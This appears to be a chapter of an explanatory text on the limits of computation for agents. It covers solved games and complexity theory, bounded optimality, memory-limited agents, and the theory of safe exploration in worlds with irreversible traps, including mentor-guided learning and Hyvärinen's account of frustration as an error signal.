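A chess or Go player knows the rules exactly, sees the whole board and faces no chance events. The player can't predict the opponent, but with unlimited computing power it could prepare for every possible reply. So if a player loses from a position it could have won or drawn, it lost only because it couldn't compute enough.

### The size of the search

In principle, a player could find perfect play by following every legal move and every reply to the end of every game. It would then work backwards from the final positions, always giving the player to move the best result available. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the size of this search for chess. If a move and its reply together offer about 1,000 possibilities, and a game lasts 40 such pairs, the number of possible games is

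$$1000^{40} = 10^{120}.$$

A computer that checked $10^{18}$ games a second would need about $3 \times 10^{94}$ years.

Two shortcuts make the search much smaller. To prove that White can at least draw, a program needs only one good move for White in each position, though it must still consider every reply by Black. At best, this halves the exponent, reducing the total to about $10^{60}$. Different move orders also often lead to the same position, so the program needs to evaluate each position only once, and chess has only about $5 \times 10^{44}$ positions. Checking them all at the same speed would still take about a billion times the age of the universe.

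A game is *weakly solved* when the result of perfect play is known from the starting position, and *strongly solved* when it is known from every position that can arise (*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, 2025).

| Game | Approximate number of positions | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 5 × 5 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ | Black wins the whole board |
| Checkers | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | Draw (2007) |
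| Othello | $10^{28}$ | Draw (2023) |
| Chess | $5 \times 10^{44}$ | Unknown |
| Go, 19 × 19 | $2 \times 10^{170}$ | Unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer's team took nearly two decades to solve checkers. According to My Modern Met's *Here’s What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers*, they built databases of about 39 trillion endgame positions and searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in the databases. Hiroki Takizawa solved Othello after exploring far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted, according to Boing Boing's *Othello solved* (2023).

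A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but researchers have complete tables only for endings. Lichess describes how programs build these tables backwards from checkmate. The tables for up to seven pieces take about 18 terabytes, and ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* gives an expected size of over 700 terabytes for eight pieces.

An agent doesn't have to solve a game to play it well. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) points out that programs such as AlphaZero reach superhuman strength without establishing the result of perfect play. According to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, games between top chess engines mostly end in draws. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that perfect play leads to a draw.

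Small changes to the rules can make a game much harder to solve. The Chinese rules of Go forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Whether a position is won can therefore depend on its history, so a program can't simply reuse a stored result. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, prove that a stored win remains valid unless the winner would have to repeat an earlier board position. Checking for this reduced their program's search about 6,000-fold compared with reusing results only when the histories matched. They also found that Black wins a 4 × 7 board by only 12 points under this rule, compared with all 28 under a simpler one.

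### Boards of any size

A large enough table could list the best move for every position on an 8 × 8 board, and a program could play perfectly by looking moves up. Researchers therefore let the board grow to $n \times n$, add pieces in proportion, and ask how the time a program needs to work out who wins from a given position grows with $n$.

*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reports that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed generalised chess to be *complete for exponential time*, and that J. M. Robson showed the same for Go under Japanese rules. This means a program can quickly translate any problem solvable in exponential time into the question of who wins from some position. Some of those problems provably have no fast solution, so there can be no fast method for deciding who wins from any given position in either game.

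The standard argument has three steps:

- Suppose a fast program could predict whether any other program stops within $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of that program. Someone could then write a program that asks for a prediction about itself and does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such fast program exists.
- Now turn the question into a game. One player claims that a program stops, and that a certain memory cell shows this at the end. To support the claim, the player states what that cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier. The opponent challenges one of these statements, and the player must support it in the same way. They continue back to the program's starting state, where they can check the last statement. A false claim always needs at least one false statement behind it, so the opponent can win exactly when the claim is false.
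- This game can last $2^n$ rounds, but the players only have to keep track of one cell, one step number and a few statements. That is little enough to represent on a board, so the last step is to construct chess positions in which the pieces act out the game.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), a set of lecture notes, uses this approach for a simpler game called Linear Chess. The pieces stand in a single row, and only the two at the border between the armies can fight.

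The proof doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Even if they can, the time needed to solve the hardest $n \times n$ chess positions grows at least as fast as $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c$ above zero.

The difficulty of generalised chess depends on how the rules prevent endless play. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Bläser and Czerner note that if the generalised game has a similar limit that grows only as a power of $n$, chess becomes *PSPACE-complete*. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. If the rules instead forbid repeated positions, chess needs exponential memory as well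 as exponential time, because the players must keep track of the whole history.

*Playing Games with Algorithms* reports only that Go under Chinese rules is at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete problems. Bläser and Czerner prove that solving the game needs exponential memory if the input includes a compact description of all past positions. The version without this description has been an open problem for more than 40 years.

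These worst-case guarantees about very large boards don't show that 8 × 8 chess is hard, or that hard positions come up often. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could reach the positions in their proof from a reasonable start, although the positions in Bläser and Czerner's proof can arise in legal play.

### Limits that rest on conjecture

Many supposed limits on computation have weaker support than this. For example, the delivery robot's search for the shortest round through a town is guaranteed to be hard only if P and NP differ. Other limits depend on more specific assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the best known of these assumptions.

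Standard methods take about $n^3$ steps to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ junctions on a map, and researchers assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. They made the same assumption about deciding whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, which takes about $n^2$ steps by the textbook method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give methods that take $n^{2.9995}$ steps for the first problem and $n^{1.9992}$ for the second.

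The practical gain is tiny. For a map with a million junctions, the improved exponent saves less than 1% of the steps, and the method's overheads could easily outweigh that saving. But researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster methods, and those arguments no longer hold.

The evidence for the assumptions was that decades of attempts had failed, and that many apparently hard problems were linked by translations. If problem A translates into problem B, then B is at least as hard as A, so a fast method for B also gives a fast method for A. One such B is the problem of finding which links in a network belong to triangles, and the AI model Claude found a fast method for it. The method takes a known way of multiplying tables of numbers and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Claude also checked the main results in Lean,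 a language for computer-verified proofs. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

Some assumptions of this kind have not been disproved. The new method doesn't help with the general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, and no known method solves that problem much faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations. But a limit based on failed attempts partly reflects how well people have searched, so it is weaker evidence than the chess theorem that an agent must fail.

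### Planning with hidden states

Planning gets harder when the agent can't see everything that matters. In a standard example called Tiger, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives an unreliable clue about where the tiger is.

A ten-step plan has to specify an action for every sequence of clues the agent might hear, which comes to 1,023 choices. With three possible actions for each, there are about $10^{488}$ plans. Tiger is still easy, because until the agent opens a door, it only needs to track how many more clues have pointed to one side than to the other.

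In general there is no such shortcut. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. This makes it at least as hard as chess with a draw rule, and whether it needs exponential time depends on the same unproved belief. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is *undecidable* if the number of steps is unlimited. No program, however much computing power it has, can determine for every such problem whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

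These theorems apply to a planner that must handle every possible problem. An agent with little memory may face a simpler problem, because it can't act on all the distinctions between histories. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) proves that such an agent's planner can merge any histories that no agent with the same memory could tell apart. Merging them loses nothing if the rewards depend only on what the agent sees and does. In Tiger, the reward depends on what is behind the door, and Nixon's guarantee for that case is too loose to be useful.

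### The best use of a limited computer

Perfect play may be the wrong standard when it is out of reach. The economist Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, in which an agent considers options until it finds one that meets a preset aspiration level. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected reward after subtracting what the agent loses by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that working out the ideal amount of deliberation for each decision also takes computation, sometimes more than the decision itself.

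They recommend judging the agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. An agent is *boundedly optimal* if it runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is a program's average score over the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long scores badly, because it loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (though their number has about 20 million digits), so at least one must be the best chess program for it. Nobody knows which.

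Suppose the delivery robot must plan a round for 30 parcels and can choose among four methods:

| Planning time | Driving time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 1 minute | 130 minutes | 131 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 120 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 115 minutes | 145 minutes |

The robot should stop planning after five minutes, even if it knows a better route exists. This illustrates Russell and Subramanian's theorem for a fixed time penalty, in which the best program runs the one method whose quality minus time penalty is highest.

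They also consider an agent whose deadline comes at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds. It has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The 7-second method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it scores 0.21 on average. The 5-second method scores 0.25, and no combination of the three does better, so the best program can leave out the most accurate method.

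An agent that doesn't know its deadline can do at least as well as one running the best program for that deadline, if its computer is four times as fast. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, until it receives a signal to act. If the deadline turns out to be $T$ seconds, one of these programs was designed for at least $T$ but less than $2T$ seconds. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than $4T$ seconds at the original speed, so the faster computer finishes them before the deadline.

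Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people. In their *resource-rational analysis*, set out in 2020, they look for the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the effort of thinking, then compare it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity by starting from a number they have just heard tend to adjust it too little. That could be sensible if each further adjustment takes as much effort as the last but improves the estimate by less. A researcher who can freely choose how much to subtract for effort can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so it is important to measure the effort separately.

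### Whether a losing player has failed

Suppose a boundedly optimal chess program estimates that it has a 30% chance of beating a strong opponent, and then loses. Bounded optimality compares it with the best program for its computer, so its regret is zero, but it has still missed its goal. If a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, it also has a reward loss of 0.3, because it expected 0.3 and got 0. The program is therefore frustrated even though no program could have a better average score on that computer.

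Still, this loss differs from rain at an outdoor concert scheduled months ahead. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, then on every turn up to and including its first losing mistake, the program had a move that would have avoided defeat. It was free to play that move but couldn't identify it in time. More computation would have helped, whereas the concert organiser could not have forecast the rain that far ahead.

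More computation doesn't always help the loser, though. On a 5 × 5 Go board, White loses to perfect play however well White plays, so White's problem is uncontrollability. Two perfect players can't both get what they want, because one player's win is the other's loss.

In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a program failed because of its computer or its design. Kharma and Schintke's program solves 5 × 5 Go in 16 minutes using six threads, while the previous best program took 5.25 hours using six processes. Much of what seemed to be a shortage of computing power was probably due to the earlier program's method.

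### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent may therefore be unable to store a solution that works everywhere, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one. For example, a delivery robot that can remember the traffic patterns of only one district should learn new ones whenever it changes districts.

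Earlier researchers modelled this by imposing a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit by treating the agent as a program running inside its environment. The environment is unbounded but the agent occupies a finite part of it, so there is always some behaviour the agent can't produce. For example, an agent with three bits of memory has eight internal states. If its surroundings never change, it must start repeating itself within eight steps, so it can't ring a bell exactly once every nine steps. A fourth bit would make this possible, but the agent still couldn't ring the bell at regular intervals longer than 16 steps.

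Their other main result is that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but this applies to agents that maximise interactivity, which rewards complex but predictable behaviour. They measure a learning agent's interactivity by how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent with an ordinary goal must keep learning. Interactivity is still a useful test of learning methods. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained it, while in standard nonlinear networks it collapsed.

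In *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, Soltanalian (2026) asks when a finite memory is enough. An agent observes the world, stores a limited summary, and only then learns which decision it must make. Its regret is the extra loss compared with having all the original evidence, so it excludes loss from uncertainty that the evidence could not have removed.

How well a robot with limited memory can answer future questions depends on how much the possible questions have in common. Suppose it sees which of a million streets are jammed, can store 1,000 bits, and will later be asked whether one random street is jammed. If each street jams independently with a 50% chance, the best summary gives the right answer only about 52% of the time. If ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, determine every jam, ten bits are enough to answer every question correctly. The example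 with independent jams resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, in which the cases a learner has seen contain no information about the ones it hasn't.

The two papers are compatible, since an agent can be too small to produce every behaviour but still large enough for its actual tasks. Soltanalian also distinguishes storing information from using it efficiently. In chess, for example, the rules determine the best move in every position, so a player that remembers the rules has all the relevant information. It can still lose because it lacks the computation to work out those moves.

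### Frustration as a falling return on computation

A limited agent must also decide when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, proposes that frustration helps people make this decision. The return on a step of thinking is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\Delta V_t}{c_t},$$

where $\Delta V_t$ is the progress it makes towards the goal and $c_t$ is its cost. Frustration arises when repeated attempts produce less progress than expected. It resembles reward loss, but it concerns progress in thinking, so it can arise long before the agent knows whether it will reach its goal.

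A lasting fall in the return is a reason to look for a new way to represent the problem. The search is worthwhile if finding and using the new method is expected to take less work than carrying on with the current one. If a mathematician expects another 100 hours of work with the current method, it makes sense to spend 30 hours finding one that solves the problem in 20. A new method can also save work on later problems. Aenugu gives the example of John Napier, who complained that long multiplications were tedious and invented logarithms, which replace them with additions.

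The proposal gives frustration a plausible use, but the evidence is mostly famous successes. It doesn't include mathematicians who gave up too early, or those who changed methods for other reasons. Aenugu acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that boredom causes people to restructure problems, and the historical examples don't show that frustration does either. The rule also requires the agent to estimate how much effort it would take to find a method it hasn't thought of yet.

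A falling return can also be misleading. Before Claude's discovery, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. The successful method used the same general idea with an older identity, published in 1981.

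## Exploring a world with irreversible mistakes

A chess player who loses can start a new game, and a bad choice in the two-treatment trials left the same options for the next choice. Some mistakes, however, can't be undone. A *trap* is a state with poor rewards from which no action leads back, and an agent that learns by exploring may enter one before it has any way of knowing it exists.

### Two identical doors

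Suppose the delivery robot reaches a building with two identical doors. One leads to a depot where it will earn a reward of 1 every day. The other leads to a cellar with no way out, where it will earn 0. Nothing the robot has seen tells it which is which. It could also stay outside, where odd jobs earn 0.3 a day. Over 10,000 days, its average regret is:

| Policy | Depot on the left | Depot on the right |
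|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go right | 10,000 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stay outside | 7,000 | 7,000 |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a version without the odd jobs to show that no agent can guarantee low regret in every world. A robot with a fixed choice of door loses everything in one of the two worlds. A robot that tosses a coin has the same average regret in both, but each time its actual regret is either 0 or 10,000. By comparison, a good learner in the bandit problem with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 lost only about 45 successes in 10,000 choices.

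The robot finds out which door was which as soon as it goes through one. By then it has all the data it needed to choose, but it can't choose again.

### The usual assumption

Most theories of reinforcement learning assume that traps don't exist. Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. They assume the process is *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Its *diameter*, $D$, is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

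According to *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), the best worst-case regret that an agent can guarantee after $T$ steps is roughly

$$\sqrt{DSAT},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The diameter matters because it limits the damage from one wrong action. At worst, the agent needs about $D$ steps to get back to where it should have been. With 100 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the formula gives a regret of about 89,000 for a diameter of 20 and about 894,000 for a diameter of 2,000. If the world contains a trap, the diameter is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

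*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) relaxes the assumption slightly. Its algorithm handles states the agent can never reach, and the regret depends on the diameter of the remaining states, but the agent must still be able to move freely among those. The full assumption is still common, as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025). Other researchers assume someone returns the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, as when a video game restarts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes in some form that no single mistake is too harmful.

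Leike shows that a less strict condition is enough. Suppose an agent acts as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy. The world is *recoverable* if the difference between the agent's prospects at that point and what they would have been had it followed the best policy all along shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. If an agent in a recoverable world learns to act optimally from wherever it is, its average regret per step goes to zero, given some conditions on how it discounts later rewards.

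### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

Since low regret is unattainable in a world with traps, theorists have looked for a weaker standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed *asymptotic optimality*. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with less weight on later rewards. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

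$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability one in every computable world $\nu$, which means every world that a computer program could simulate, given a source of random numbers if necessary. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero, so the agent can go on making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. In the cellar, every policy earns 0, so the trapped robot counts as optimal even though its regret grows by 1 every day. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this is odd and think it is probably unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps.

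A computable policy that never acts at random cannot meet even this standard in every computable world, because some computable world rewards every action except the one the policy is about to choose. Randomness makes the standard achievable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq, which explores at random moments when it expects to learn a lot. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts later rewards at a constant rate.

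### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability one, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. The theorem depends on precise definitions of that ability and of the worlds it covers.

Destruction is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would destroy the agent with at least a fixed positive probability. If this stops being true, Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated*. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would also have lost much of their ordinary ability, since even a pen can be dangerous.

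The *No Heaven* assumption is that the agent's rewards never settle permanently near the maximum. An agent whose rewards stayed near the maximum forever would have no reason to explore.

Suppose the robot often passes a quay with a low kerb. If it drives at the kerb, there is a 1% chance that it will go over and sink. The main step of the proof shows that it must try this infinitely often:

- Suppose the robot would drive at the kerb exactly three times and then never again, however often it came back to the quay.
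- Now imagine a second world that is identical until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is perfect forever. This world is computable, so the robot must learn to act optimally there too.
- The robot never makes a fourth attempt, so it sees exactly the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up perfect rewards, and by the No Heaven assumption its own prospects stay below perfect by more than a vanishing amount. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
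- The same argument rules out every other finite number of attempts. The chance of surviving $N$ attempts is $0.99^N$, which is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

A similar argument, which adds one step at a time, covers plans with several steps. The theorem also applies to any other event, so the robot will, for example, eventually paint the town hall blue unless that becomes impossible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only dangers that the agent encounters for a lasting share of its time. According to Cohen and colleagues, the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

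The theorem doesn't specify how soon destruction comes. If the robot drove at the kerb on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 15 attempts in its first 45 years and have an 86% chance of surviving them all. The robot would also count as "incapacitated" if the town gradually raised the kerb until the risk shrank towards zero and the robot faced no other danger, even though it had only become safer.

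The strongest objection to the conclusion is that asymptotic optimality demands too much. The robot has to keep testing the quay because in some possible world, however unlikely, the next attempt brings paradise. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is a bad goal for an agent in a dangerous world. Leike had already noted informally that an agent must either fall into a trap or fail to be asymptotically optimal.

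### How AIXI escapes

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs up every computable world, isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. It explores only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. Each day it can take a reward of 0.5 or pull a lever. The lever either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance that the lever always gives 0 and a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start, with the remaining 25% spread over later days. The agent gives each day's reward 90% of the weight of the previous day's.

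Pulling the lever on the first day, and giving up if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore. But if it tries again on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never pulls the lever again. If the lever starts giving rewards on day 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on. Leike reports that Laurent Orseau, who proved that AIXI has this flaw, called it the "good enough effect".

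For the same reason, a Bayesian agent can give up and stay on the quay once the chance of paradise is too small to justify the risk of sinking. It misses possible rewards but avoids the repeated attempts that the theorem requires.

This doesn't make AIXI safe. At the two doors, an even prior gives it a 50% chance of choosing the cellar if it goes in. Leike proves that whatever AIXI does first, some prior makes that action look almost certain to be ruinous and any other look almost ideal. Leike also constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from a given routine probably leads to zero reward forever. An agent with that prior keeps to the routine as long as it earns reasonably high reward, so it never discovers whether the belief is true.

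### Letting someone else explore

An agent can avoid exploring dangers itself if it can ask someone who already knows about them. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to a mentor, who chooses its actions. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, its expected rewards are at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

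Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. But it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, so the guarantee covers only its exploration.

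Plaut and colleagues studied how often an agent must ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe altogether. At each step the agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action $y$ has a probability $\mu(x,y)$ of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means the mentor would certainly survive and the agent certainly won't.

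They assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $L$ limits how quickly the advice gets worse with distance.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Suppose that each day the robot reads a river gauge, which is equally likely to show any value from 0 to 1, and then takes the bridge or the ferry. The gauge's range is divided into 10,000 equal bands. In each band, one option is safe and the other has a small risk, which rises to 1 in 20,000 at the middle. The safe option varies independently from band to band, so asking about one band reveals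 nothing about the others.

Over a million days, a robot that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 bands unexplored. If it guesses wrongly in half of those, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is then about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly survive. This result depends on the number of bands. With a million bands, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the robot would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it never chose correctly.

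### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and can learn. Suppose the robot knows that the mentor takes the bridge whenever the river is below some level and the ferry otherwise. After 1,000 questions on random days, the robot will be unsure about only around 0.2% of the gauge's range. The earlier example allowed any combination of answers for the 10,000 bands, so the robot could not infer the remaining answers from a few questions.

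The *VC dimension* measures this difference. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. This number is 1 for the water-level rule and 10,000 for the bands. Plaut and colleagues require that the VC dimension be finite and that the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the class instead needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the opponent could force on the best learner.

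Their algorithm combines two methods:

- It gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks at random times to keep these weights up to date.
- Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks.

The weights make mistakes rare, and local generalisation ensures that each remaining mistake carries little risk. As the planned run gets longer, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero. This guarantee is much stronger than the average regret per step going to zero, which an agent could achieve and still be certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

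The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. An agent that matches a reckless mentor will have low regret and a short life.

### High reward as well as survival

In that model, the agent only has to survive, and regret compares the agent with the mentor in the same sequence of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the result to agents that also want high rewards and whose actions can permanently change what happens next. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned on its own path from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to the depot and the robot goes to the cellar, the robot's regret is nearly the length of the run.

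Local generalisation now also means that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. A small deviation from the mentor could still put the agent on a worse path for the rest of the run, losing up to $T$ rewards. But under the earlier algorithm, the total effect of such deviations shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. It shrinks fast enough that, even when multiplied by $T$, it adds up to a regret that is a vanishing share of the run. The number of questions is also a vanishing share.

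The improvement can be extremely slow. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the limit on the share of steps with a question is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and treating the range of situations as fixed, this gives the following for a run of a million steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
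| 100 | 93% |

With 100 numbers, the share would still be 87% in a run of a trillion steps. These shares are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent data at the start could reduce them considerably.

The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do in general. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. The two spots usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a similarity measure that treated the X-rays as very different.

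*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a pessimistic Bayesian agent, a version of AIXI, that leaves exploration to one or more mentors. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations where it can't rule out low ones. Its regret relative to the best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, and it asks its mentors for help less and less often. The paper also proves that the agent never takes a simple unsafe action that its mentors would never take.

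### Where knowledge of danger comes from

One objection is that no real agent starts out as ignorant as the robot at the two doors. Animals avoid cliffs without having fallen off one, and engineers can program a robot to stay away from water. The destruction theorem doesn't apply to agents with such knowledge, because it assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable world in advance. A robot that knows that driving off a quay never leads to paradise has no reason to try it.

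Knowledge of this kind helps only if it is correct. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a bandit with a high-reward arm that could be a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly implied that the world was mostly safe kept pulling that arm and had high rates of catastrophe. A cautious agent that judged actions by their value in the worst world it considered plausible avoided this failure, but had substantially more regret when the world was fairly safe.

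*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows what an agent can achieve with prior knowledge and no mentor. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and it can choose to do nothing in unfamiliar ones. It learns only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This works if doing nothing is safe, as it might be for a robot outside a strange building, but a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

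Some of the starting knowledge comes from milder mistakes. A person who has had food poisoning may take more care with food afterwards, though Plaut and colleagues note that their model doesn't include this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to make a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. But the parents had to learn this too, and people learned much of what they know about deadly dangers from the deaths of others.

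A group can therefore learn about a trap that no member could safely learn about alone. Suppose 1,000 robots face the two doors and can talk to each other by radio. If each picks a door by tossing a coin, about 500 end up in the cellar. If one goes first and reports what it finds, the group loses at most one robot and can recover from a mistake that is irreversible for that robot. Inherited fears and safety rules can work the same way, protecting later individuals from mistakes that harmed earlier ones.

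This protection doesn't cover dangers unlike anything the group's members have met. It also fails if the first mistake harms everyone, for instance if opening the wrong door floods the whole town.

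## Hyvärinen's theory of frustration as an error signal

In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen argues that an agent registers failure as an error signal, which it needs to learn, and that people experience this signal as suffering. Since no real agent has enough data or computation to avoid errors, he concludes that an intelligent agent has to suffer.

### From a complex world to suffering

Buddhist and Stoic philosophers usually describe suffering as not getting what one wants, while Eric Cassell describes it as perceiving a threat to oneself as an intact person. Hyvärinen's *Summary of “Painful Intelligence”* (2024) builds on both definitions and treats frustration and threat as error signals. Frustration is a shortfall that has already happened, and a threat is the prediction of a shortfall that is large and probable enough to matter.

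The chapter *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* sets out the causal argument:

- The world is too complex for the data and computing power that any real agent has. The agent also pursues rewards that evolution or a programmer chose for it, and it can't decide that it has had enough.
- The agent therefore can't perceive or predict the world accurately, which Hyvärinen calls uncertainty. It also can't reliably get what it wants, which is uncontrollability. Its endless pursuit of rewards, some of them bad for it, is "unsatisfactoriness".
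- Its plans and predictions therefore go wrong. It computes the errors so that it can do better next time.
- In a conscious agent, these error signals produce the feeling of suffering.

The earlier cases support the first three steps only under certain conditions, since complexity leads to failure only if the agent's goals depend on the parts of the world it can't handle.

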